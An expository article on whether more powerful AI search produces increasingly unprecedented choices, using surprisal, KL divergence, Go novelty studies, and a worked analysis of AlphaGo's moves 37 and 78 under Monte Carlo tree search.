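# Whether stronger search finds increasingly unprecedented strategies and designs

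## What a search is and how the novelty of its choices is measured

In artificial intelligence, a search is any process that generates candidate actions or designs, scores them and keeps the best. A Go program searches when it simulates thousands of continuations before placing a stone. Other examples are a program that asks a language model for a hundred solutions to a coding problem and submits the one that passes the most tests, and an evolutionary algorithm that mutates a population of circuit designs over many generations. These processes sometimes return answers that no expert would have proposed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of such surprises from across machine learning, most of them first-hand from the researchers involved.

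People often infer from stories like these that a search given more computation will make choices less and less like anything tried before. Engineers who hope for discoveries would welcome that, but people who work on AI safety have reason to worry, since an unprecedented choice may take a system into conditions that no data or test has covered. Anecdotes cannot settle whether the inference is right, because people rarely report the times a powerful search returned the usual answer. Settling it requires a clear definition of what increases when a search gets stronger and a way to measure how unfamiliar its choices are.

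### The parts of a search

The prior is the set of probabilities that a system gives to candidates before it searches. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned its prior from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started without any human games. The evaluator scores the candidates, and can be a neural network that estimates the chance of winning, a simulator, a fitness function or a suite of tests. Selection is the rule that keeps the high-scoring candidates and drops the rest. In most systems, it also steers what the system generates next.

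A few evaluators, called exact checkers here, are right about every possible candidate. The standard example is a program that checks formal proofs. All other evaluators are approximate, and selecting strongly on their scores can favour candidates that score well because of the evaluator's errors.

Search power means how many candidates a search effectively compares, and the unit depends on the kind of search. Go engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and runs more simulations of moves that look promising, so the natural unit is the simulation, or "visit". Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, varied the strength of the open-source engine KataGo by capping its visits. Language models usually search by best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, so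 the unit is the sample. In artificial evolution, search power is population size times the number of generations.

Training is also a search, though a slow one. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, explains that in self-play the system keeps trying strategies, adopts whatever works against its current self, and builds "micro discoveries" on top of each other millions of times.

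The definition includes the word "effectively" because a million near-identical samples amount to very few comparisons. Engines also differ in more than search budget. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a study of how novices think about unfamiliar games, separates the depth of an agent's search from the sophistication of its evaluation. Improving either can make play stronger, so when a stronger engine plays a stranger move, the extra search may or may not be the cause. A clean test would vary only the number of candidates and hold the prior and the evaluator fixed, but most of the famous comparisons change all three at once.

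More search might reach stranger options because it gives unlikely candidates more chances to appear. A candidate with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in ten independent draws and about a 63% chance in ten thousand. To be chosen, it must also receive a higher score from the evaluator than every familiar candidate, so extra search only confirms the familiar answer when that answer is the best available.

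### Three separate claims

The worry about powerful search bundles together three claims:

1. More search reaches less familiar options.
2. This continues without levelling off as search power grows.
3. The options reached lie beyond what anyone has tested.

Novelty can rise with search power and still level off. For example, a search might find stranger and stranger designs for a month and then run out. Unfamiliar results can also be known to be correct, since a theorem prover might produce proofs unlike any in the literature while an exact checker verifies each one.

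The tested range is the set of conditions for which data or tests show how well the evaluator works. A system can leave this range even when it makes a familiar choice. For example, a driving program might brake just as human drivers do, but on a road surface missing from all its tests.

### Surprisal and KL divergence

To call a choice unfamiliar is to compare it with something. That something is the reference distribution: the record of past choices, or a model of it. If the reference gives a choice $x$ the probability $q(x)$, then the surprisal of the choice is

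$$-\log_2 q(x)$$

in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. A coin flip carries one bit, and a choice with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten.

During the match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing its famous move 37 at 1 in 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) repeats this figure. If a player chose at random among 250 legal moves, each move would have a probability of 1 in 250, or about 8 bits. AlphaGo's estimate for move 37 is 40 times lower than that. The 13.3 bits therefore reflect both the number of alternatives and what the model had learned about human play, which is that people avoid moves of this kind.

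High surprisal is easy to achieve, though. A player who moved at random among those 250 options would average at least about 8 bits a move under any model of human play, and usually much more, since real players concentrate on a handful of moves. The probabilities of rare moves also add up. If 200 of the 250 moves had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, humans would still play one of them about once every fifty turns. A single surprising choice is therefore weak evidence that a player, or a search, differs from the reference.

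For that one needs an average over many choices, and the standard average is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Let $P$ be the distribution of the search's choices and $Q$ the reference. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This divergence is the average surprisal under $Q$ of choices drawn from $P$, minus their average surprisal under $P$ itself. Suppose that in some position humans play move A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, while a search plays A and C half the time each. The search's moves average 3.4 bits of surprisal under the human reference and 1 bit under the search's own distribution, so the divergence is 2.4 bits. If more computation leads the search to play C every time, the divergence rises to 6.6 bits.

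No way of choosing among these three moves can score higher, because the divergence can never exceed the surprisal of the least likely option. The claim that novelty grows without levelling off therefore cannot hold for a fixed, finite list of options and a fixed reference that gives each of them some probability. Novelty in this sense can keep growing only if the space of options also grows, through longer games, bigger designs or new kinds of component.

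KL divergence becomes infinite if a search makes even one choice that the reference distribution gives zero probability. Many possible choices never appear in historical records, so analysts either use a reference model that gives every option a nonzero probability or switch to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that compares each of two distributions with their average and is always finite.

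### Leaving the record: professional Go since 1950

Chess writers have long used a simpler test of novelty, which is to find the first move that departs from all recorded games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied this test to Go in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They built two indices from more than 5.8 million decisions made by professional players from 1950 to 2021, limited to the first 60 moves of each game.

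The Decision Quality Index compares each move with the one that KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, chose in the same position. KataGo estimated the win rate after each of the two moves, using 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision and 58 billion in total. The index is 100% minus the gap between the two win rates, so a move with a win rate three percentage points below that of KataGo's choice scores 97%.

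The Novelty Index can be calculated without an engine. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence of moves unprecedented and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose sequence becomes unprecedented at move 10 therefore scores 50, and games where this happens later score lower.

Quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose steeply after AlphaGo won its match in 2016 and strong engines became available in 2017. Novelty had gradually declined for decades, simply because games took longer to depart from recorded sequences as the archive grew. After AlphaGo, this trend reversed sharply, and players began to depart from recorded sequences earlier.

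Shin and colleagues regressed the quality of each move on whether it came after the arrival of superhuman AI, whether it was the game's novel move, and the interaction of the two, controlling for the player and the move number. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored 0.608 points below other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.598 points, and novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than that. This narrowed the gap between novel and other moves to about 0.09 points, roughly 15% of its earlier size.

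The regression counts only one move in each game as novel, the first to produce a sequence that no one had played before. Later moves count as "not novel," even though they also belong to unprecedented sequences. The coefficients therefore describe the move where a game first departs from earlier play, and they are weak evidence of how well professionals handle unfamiliar positions in general.

Had the players simply memorized the engines' moves? Shin and colleagues ran several checks.

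- About 40% of human moves matched the engine's choice. The remaining 60% improved too.
- Quality rose in moves 21 to 50, where memorizing the right answer for each position is not feasible.
- It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just deviated from the engine's line.
- When they added 600,000 engine moves to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, the jump in human novelty hardly changed.

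Memorization therefore cannot be the full explanation. They leave open whether AI raised novelty and novelty in turn raised quality. A natural experiment supports the claim that AI raised quality, though not necessarily novelty. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new engines, failed to improve significantly while their peers did. However, KataGo supplied the scores, so if players adopted an engine's preferences, sound or unsound, their play would register as better.

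Shin and colleagues report that more than half of all first-novel moves came before move 10, and that 99% of openings had become unprecedented by move 21.

"Never seen before" is too weak a test of novelty in Go, because the possible games vastly outnumber the recorded ones. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, puts the number of possible games within the first seven moves at 94 quadrillion, against an archive of some 118,000 human games since 1600. Almost every professional game has therefore spent most of its length in positions that had never occurred before, and club players reach such positions too.

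### Differences in structure

A stronger test would measure how far a choice lies from its nearest precedents. The first step is to remove meaningless differences. A Go board looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection, so one opening can appear in the record under as many as eight sets of coordinates. Beheim standardized every game so that the first stone falls in the top-right quadrant. Four centuries of play then contain only 256 distinct two-move openings, eight of which account for 90% of games.

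Comparing whole openings requires a more complex measure. Beheim used edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of moves into another. In his example, two games from 1916 and 2017 first differ at the fourth move, so the first-departure test separates them almost at once. But both later include the same five-move sequence in one corner, at different points in the game, so the edit distance between them is small.

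Measured this way, superhuman AI changed Go openings much less. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between one year's opening moves and the previous year's spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. On a map of openings 50 moves deep, no new cluster formed after 2016. By contrast, players in the early twentieth century produced a burst of radically new openings without computers.

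This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because players left known sequences earlier but stayed within families of openings that were already decades old. A later review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), concludes that short-term novelty is a poor guide to lasting change, and adds that opening diversity had been falling since the early 1980s, well before the engines arrived.

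The answer can depend on which features one compares. Cerioli and colleagues treated the Go board as a network in which groups of stones and contested areas influence one another, and computed a "tension" score that rises when a single move can disrupt several areas at once. Professional play has moved closer to the engines' on this score since 2016, though the rise began around 2008, before AlphaGo. Simpler features showed no such shift. Modern professionals place stones slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with the opponent's stones, whereas the mixed field of tournament engines in the same study did the opposite.

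For most of the game, a program that moved at random produced the highest tension. Random moves score high on a measure of distance from ordinary play, as they do on surprisal.

### Expert judgement, and new combinations against new principles

The most natural way to exclude noise is to ask people who know the field. Patent law applies a version of this test by requiring that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the art. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) mentions a three-dimensional chip design, produced by an AI program, that had passed this test a quarter of a century earlier.

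The gap between expert opinion and a mechanical count is clearest in writing. Researchers often measure a text's novelty by counting how many of its n-grams, or short runs of words, are absent from a reference corpus. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. N-gram novelty was positively related to the experts' judgments of creativity, but about 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter were not judged creative. In text from open-source language models, but not in human writing, higher n-gram novelty also went with lower scores for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression works in its context.

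Experts are slow and expensive to consult, and they may reward whatever suits current taste. Go professionals who watched AlphaGo's move 37 wondered at first whether the operator had made a mistake. Their astonishment was good evidence that the move was unfamiliar, but it couldn't show whether the move was strong.

Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever produced it, even if others have had it before. An idea is H-creative if it is also new to history. According to Silver's account, AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that humans had refined over centuries, which was only P-creative. It later dropped some of them in favour of variations that no human knew, which were H-creative. A study that measures only how far a system has moved from its own starting point would count the rediscovery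 as novel, whereas one that compares the system's play with human records would not.

Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity follows the rules of an accepted style of thinking and finds ideas within it that nobody had reached. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, which makes possible ideas that could not have arisen before. Her example of the last is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. In her earlier *Precis of The creative mind* (1994), she used the labels "improbabilist" for new combinations and "impossibilist" for ideas that the old rules could not have produced.

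Probability-based measures such as surprisal work well for improbable combinations, because the reference assigns them some probability. They work less well for ideas from outside the space. The reference has no entry for such an idea, so its surprisal is infinite, which gives little information about how novel it is.

The distinction also limits what one can conclude from games. Every legal Go move lies inside a space that the rules fix in advance, so a Go engine can overturn human convention but cannot transform the game. Boden conceded that the boundary is not sharp, because any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Anyone who claims that stronger search finds new principles, rather than unlikely arrangements of known ones, needs to make that judgement explicit.

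### Novelty without end

None of these measures yet captures the idea of a process that keeps on surprising. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offered a definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, strategies, versions of an agent). An observer watches, and at each time $t$ has a statistical model, built from everything seen so far, that predicts a later artifact $T$ with some error $\ell(t,T)$. The system counts as open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

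- Novelty: for a model frozen at any time $t$, and for any future artifact $T$, there is a still later artifact $T'$ with a higher expected error.
- Learnability: for any given future artifact, a model that has seen more of the history has a lower expected error.

The learnability requirement rules out noise. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of static. A television that jumps between unrelated channels keeps surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next one. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student would find them new and instructive, and a vastly knowledgeable alien would not find them new.

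They classify AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers under this definition. During training, it produced strategies full of moves that professionals would rarely play. People could learn from these strategies, but later versions of AlphaGo still beat the people who had learned from them.

In the other examples from Hughes and colleagues, however, novelty levels off. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, began to level off in novelty after about a month because the richness of its tasks and the size of its network were limited. They expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, to level off once its agents can handle every terrain the program can describe. They call a system like AdA "finitely" open-ended, which is fair, because its novelty rose with more search and then stopped rising.

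A system could meet the definition forever and still not be "endless" in the usual sense. The novelty condition requires that some later artifact always be harder to predict, but not by any minimum amount. A prediction error that climbs from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and never reaches 1, satisfies the condition even though it has levelled off for practical purposes. Anyone who argues that novelty grows without limit has to show that the increments stay large, which the definition does not require.

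*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) treats the same definition as a reason for concern. If a system keeps producing less predictable artifacts, an observer today gives ever lower probability to what it will produce, and so cannot foresee whether those artifacts will be safe. This inference is valid for systems that meet the definition, but it applies only partly to searches with an explicit evaluator. Sheth and colleagues in effect allow this when they note that a clear reward function makes a trained agent's behavior somewhat predictable. An observer can expect the output of such a search to score well, but may still not know what it will look like.

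### New to humans, new to the evaluator

Whether a strange choice is untested also depends on whom it surprises. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study of what chess players can learn from an engine, divides knowledge into what humans and machines share, what only humans have and what only machines have, and places AlphaGo's move 37 in the last group. A move that is new to people may still be familiar to the evaluator, which may have scored many similar positions during training and been corrected by the results of finished games. The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero discovered were unknown to professional players, but the program had played them extensively in training.

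The reverse case causes more trouble. A design can look unremarkable to an engineer yet differ, in a way that affects its score, from everything the evaluator has been tested on. The measures in this section that compare against human play or writing would all rate such a design as familiar. Checking whether it lies in the tested range requires comparing it with the evaluator's training data and test results, which are usually harder to obtain than records of four centuries of Go games.

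## AlphaGo's move 37 and how tree search overrides a learned habit

AlphaGo learned Go by imitating people, but its network gave a human player only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37, its most famous move. Its designers published how the program works, so we can trace the steps from a human habit to a move like that and estimate how much search it takes to depart from the habit.

### What AlphaGo learned before it searched

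*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Its policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, and the tree search uses these probabilities as its prior. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the network on about 29 million positions from strong players' games on KGS, an internet Go server. On positions kept out of training, the most accurate version's top choice matched the human move 57% of the time.

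The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards moves that won. The self-play copy beat the original imitation network in more than 80% of games. The team mainly used it to generate games for training the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

In each game used to train the evaluator, the imitating network played the opening moves, up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one move at random from all the legal ones, and the self-play network finished the game. From each of more than 30 million games, the team kept only the position right after the random move. Because the evaluator had learned from millions of positions that followed a random move, a move that no human would play could still lead to a position similar to many in its training data.

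AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a fast, crude policy plays from a position to the end of the game to see who wins. This policy matched human moves only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo scored a position by averaging the rollout's result with the value network's estimate.

In the team's internal tournament, the full program on one machine had an Elo rating of 2,890, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. The policy network alone, with no search, had a rating of 1,517.

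### One simulation

A search repeats the same short routine thousands of times, building a tree of possible continuations as it goes:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. At each position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the value network and a rollout score the position there.
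3. It adds that score to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.
4. Once about 40 simulations have passed through a move at the edge, the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves available there.

In the selection rule, $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of all simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. $N(s,a)$ counts those simulations, and the sum under the square root counts all simulations through the position. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, and the constant $c$ sets how much it matters. The published AlphaGo used $c = 5$.

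The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior and few visits. It dominates early in the search, so the program mostly examines moves a human would play. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, while the bonuses of the other moves slowly grow. As the search continues, the scores gradually replace the bonus as the main influence on which moves the program examines.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

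### Move 37

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players conventionally make such moves closer to the edge. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, according to Bailey's 2017 essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* AlphaGo won the game, and the stone turned out to be well placed for a fight about a hundred moves later.

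The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from the DeepMind team, and Google published it just after the match. AlphaGo's prior is a model of human play, so the team could read the number from it. But the published version of that model was trained on games from the KGS server, which DeepMind later classed as amateur, and a network trained on KGS games predicts professionals' moves less accurately than KGS players' moves. No one can check the estimate by counting how often people play the move, because the position had never occurred before. The 13.3 bits of surprisal are best read as a network's estimate of how likely a strong amateur was to play the move.

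It remains unclear whether move 37 was better than the conventional alternatives, and by how much. AlphaGo won the game, but it also won three others in the match, so the win alone does not show that the move was good. AlphaGo's own evaluation is not conclusive either, because the version that played in Seoul later lost all 100 of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Neither Google's account of the match nor DeepMind's retrospective ten years later gives a stronger program's score for move 37 against the alternatives.

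It is also unclear how much the search that ran during the game contributed to the move. Bailey argues that the move needed a very high value to overcome its tiny prior, and that this value must have come from self-play, because the rollout policy had learned from human games. That is plausible, although a search can also find value by looking several moves ahead. The contribution is even harder to isolate in the version that played Lee in Seoul, because its value network had learned from games AlphaGo played with search switched on. The team had repeated that process several times, so the network's evaluations already reflected the results of earlier searches.

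### How much search an unlikely move needs

Bailey also asks whether AlphaGo might never have examined move 37. Under AlphaGo's selection rule, an unvisited move's bonus grows with the square root of the number of simulations, so with enough simulations the search examines every move whose prior is above zero. However, the search can end before it reaches a particular move.

Take a position with two moves of interest. The favourite has a prior of 0.5 and has received nearly all the visits so far. The rival has none, and the search provisionally values it 0.1 below the favourite, which is 5 percentage points of winning probability. With $c = 5$ and $N$ simulations so far, the search first examines a rival with prior $p$ when

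$$5p\sqrt{N} > 0.1 + \frac{2.5\sqrt{N}}{1+N}.$$

| Rival's prior | Surprisal under the prior | Simulations before the first look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1,190 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 49,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 4.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 401 million |

At large budgets, reaching a move 10 times less likely takes about 100 times as many simulations. The surprisal a search can reach therefore grows with the logarithm of its budget, by half a bit per doubling. At small budgets, the favourite's own bonus distorts this pattern, but at large ones that bonus is negligible.

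AlphaGo could run 50,000 simulations quickly. Its rollouts ran at about 1,000 per second on each processor thread, measured on an empty board, and the single-machine version had 48 processors. With one thread on each, the search could at best have reached a 1 in 10,000 move in about a second. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors, and DeepMind did not publish the value of $c$ for the Seoul match.

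AlphaGo can examine a better move and still not play it, because it plays the most visited move. If the rival proves to be 0.1 better than the favourite once examined, every further simulation goes to it, but the favourite already has 49,500 visits. The rival needs about as many to overtake it, which brings the total to roughly 99,000 simulations. If the first look instead leaves the rival 0.1 behind, that single visit halves its bonus, and the second look comes only after about 180,000 simulations. Unlikely moves that work only with a precise follow-up are most at risk, because a single simulation will often miss the follow-up.

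The wait also depends on the state of the game. AlphaGo Zero, for example, gives an unexamined move a provisional value of 0, which represents an even game. If the program has a 55% chance of winning, the gap is 0.1, and it needs about 49,500 simulations before it examines a 1 in 10,000 move. At an 80% chance, the gap is 0.6 and it needs about 1.45 million. A program therefore searches more narrowly when it is well ahead and considers unfamiliar moves sooner when it is behind, so its play can be conventional in one game and strange in the next, even with the same search budget.

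### Move 78

Lee won game four after wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre at move 78. *The Story of AlphaGo*, by the Go school Go Magic, puts AlphaGo about ten points ahead at that point. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's answer at move 79 was a mistake, but its estimated chance of winning stayed at around 70% until about move 87, when it collapsed.

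The worked example suggests why AlphaGo could find move 37 but overlook move 78. AlphaGo chose move 37 at the root of its tree, where every simulation starts. An opponent's reply several moves ahead is deeper in the tree, and only a fraction of the simulations reach it. If 1% of a million simulations reach the position where Lee has to choose, that position gets 10,000 visits, about a fifth of what a 1 in 10,000 move needed in the example. A search can therefore find a surprising move at the root and still miss an equally surprising reply deeper in the tree.

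The move's low prior can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo still answered badly once the stone was on the board and the prior no longer mattered. Either the program misjudged the resulting positions or it searched the wrong continuations. Researchers later built attacks that steer Go programs into positions they misjudge.

Lee Sedol found move 78 with no tree search, or at least nothing close to thousands of simulations a second, yet it has the same estimated surprisal as AlphaGo's move 37. Both moves stand out because people picked them from five games after the fact.

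### Tree search as a penalty that fades

The two-move example describes a single position. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved something more general about how such searches depart from their priors. Let $y$ be a way of dividing the visits among the legal moves, $q$ the search's current value estimates and $\pi_\theta$ the prior. They showed that the selection rule steers the visits towards the solution of

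$$\max_y\;\Big[\,\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y)\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of legal moves. The search acts as though it maximises value minus a penalty for leaving the prior. Nobody had designed it to do so, since AlphaGo's team had arrived at the selection rule by hand.

The weight $\lambda_N$ falls once the simulations outnumber the legal moves, and for large $N$ it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 250 legal moves and $c = 5$, it is about 0.022 after 50,000 simulations and 0.0022 after five million.

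The divergence here averages over the prior's moves, whereas the measure of novelty in the previous section averaged over the search's choices. It therefore penalises neglecting moves that the prior favours. The penalty is infinite if $y$ gives no visits to a move with a positive prior, so the ideal division always gives a habitual move some share of the visits, though that share can be close to zero.

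How suddenly can that happen? Grill and colleagues give the exact solution, in which each move's share is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose there are only two legal moves, a habitual one with prior 0.9999 and a rival with prior 0.0001 whose value is 0.1 higher, and suppose the search already knows both values. With $c = 5$, the ideal share of the rival is 0.03% at 1,000 simulations, 50% at 10,000 and 84% at 100,000. The change comes once the weight on the prior has dropped below the difference in value. A small increase in search can therefore leave play looking entirely conventional or flip it to a move that was almost absent before, depending on which side of that threshold the search was on.

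A real search lags behind this ideal because it adds visits one at a time and needs some of them to establish that the rival move is better. Grill and colleagues list this delay among the weaknesses of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which applied the same method to chess and other games. Their variant, which computes the exact solution, outperformed the original in tests on Atari games and control tasks, especially when simulations were scarce.

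As the penalty fades, the search's choice depends more on estimated value and less on habit. If the habitual move has the highest value, extra simulations will concentrate on it, so the theorem does not support the broader claim that more search means more novelty.

### A little search makes play more human

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a program's moves match people's when search starts to override the prior. They first measured how often the top choice of networks that imitate human players matched the move a person made. Then they added a small tree search, with 50 simulations per move, and varied $c$. Lowering $c$ gives the value estimates more influence over the search and the imitation network less.

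For chess they used Maia, a family of networks each trained on Lichess games by players in a narrow rating band. For Go they trained a network on professional games up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016, most of them played before professionals could study with strong engines. The table gives the percentage of human moves each setting predicted correctly, with a standard error of about 0.1 or less.

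| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

In every row, agreement with people first rises and then falls below where it started, probably because people also plan. An imitating network reproduces their first impressions but not their calculation, so it misses moves that a player finds by reading ahead. A little search supplies that calculation, but relying on search more goes beyond what the players do. The differences between ratings fit this explanation. For players rated 1100, the best setting was $c = 5$ and the gain was tiny, while for those rated 1900, it was $c = 2$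 and the gain was more than a point. Jacob and colleagues also found that each chess network gained more from search when predicting players stronger than those it had learned from.

Over much of this range, play also became more humanlike as it became stronger. With some settings, the program with search beat the network without it in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves better, so a stronger program does not always play less like people.

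The experiment varied the weight on the prior and kept the number of simulations at 50, so it only indirectly tests the effect of more search. Grill and colleagues' formula implies that, in a chess position with 35 legal moves, $c = 0.5$ with 50 simulations puts roughly the same weight on the prior as $c = 2$ with about 2,200. But a search with 2,200 simulations would also have much better value estimates, so some of the disagreement at $c = 0.5$ may be error from trusting poor estimates rather than discovery. The changes were also small. Even at the lowest setting, search reduced agreement for the strongest chess players by less than one percentage point compared with the plain imitator.

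### Why a more human prior made a better search

AlphaGo's team could use either of two policy networks as the prior. The one trained by self-play was a much stronger player, but the full program did better with the one trained to imitate people. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans collectively choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas training to win pushes a network towards the single move it rates best.

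Under the selection rule, a more confident prior makes the search slower to examine alternatives. Suppose a human-trained prior gives the favourite 0.5 and a good alternative 0.05. With the other numbers as before, the search examines the alternative after 11 simulations. If a self-play prior gives the favourite 0.95 and the alternative 0.001, the search examines it after about 1,800. A prior inside a search has to supply candidates worth checking, and a confident prior supplies few. An evaluator, by contrast, doesn't need to be diverse, so AlphaGo did better with a value network trained on the stronger self-play policy's games than with one trained on the human-trained policy's games.

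The variety in human play gave AlphaGo's search more alternatives to the most common move than the stronger network did, which is slightly odd if human habit is seen as something search has to escape.

### AlphaGo Zero and departures that accumulate

In AlphaGo, every search started from the same prior, learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program in which search changes the prior. Its single network starts with random weights and outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. In training, the program played itself, running 1,600 simulations per move. After each batch of games, the team adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits each move had received in the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network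 then guided the next searches, whose results became the next training targets.

Because of this loop, departures from the starting point add up. With the constants from the earlier example, a search of 1,600 simulations never tries a move with a prior below about 1 in 1,200. If it finds a good move just above that limit, training raises the move's prior, and the next round's search tries it early and can spend simulations on what follows. A later search with the same budget may therefore reach moves that the first could not. Each doubling of the simulations in a single search adds half a bit of reachable surprisal, while a training loop can add far more over many modest searches.

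The loop can also lead the network to rate a good move even lower if the search never tries it. Grill and colleagues point out that training on visit counts improves the prior only for moves that the search has tried at least once. AlphaGo Zero counteracts this by mixing random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. With 250 legal moves, the noise adds an average of 0.001 to each move's prior, ten times the prior that AlphaGo gave to move 37. The noise is very uneven, so a few moves get most of it in any one search.

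As AlphaGo Zero moved away from its random starting play, it at first came closer to human play. A network that picks moves at random matches a professional's move well under 1% of the time. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's network gave its highest probability to the professional's actual move in 49.0% of positions, though it had never seen a human game. A network of the same design trained on human games managed 54.3%, but when both were used with search, AlphaGo Zero's was stronger within the first day of training. Silver and colleagues take this lower agreement and greater strength as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

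A later run complicates that reading. The team trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days. It became far stronger than the earlier self-taught player, yet it agreed with professionals more often, in 51.3% of positions, so by this measure it was the less unusual of the two. The bigger network may simply be better at recognising good moves, whoever plays them, and the two runs differed in both the network and the length of training.

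Some of the departures were real and lasting, but the new corner sequences came late in training. After 47 hours, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence was still one that professionals also play. It also learned in a different order from people. Ladders, a pattern of repeated threats that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them much later than other tactics.

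Search during play still made the program much stronger, even though the network had been trained on search results. The 40-day network on its own, always playing the move it rated most probable, had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With five seconds of tree search per move, the same network had a rating of 5,185. Because the network was the same, the gain came from search, but Elo measures playing strength and not how unusual the moves found by search were.

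### Search in games with hidden information

Go players can see the whole board, which makes it easy to build a tree of continuations. In Stratego, a board wargame, neither player can see which pieces the opponent has placed where. Google DeepMind (2022) considered tree search too hard to scale to the game. Its program DeepNash relied on a strategy learned through self-play and reached the top three in the all-time human rankings of a large online platform.

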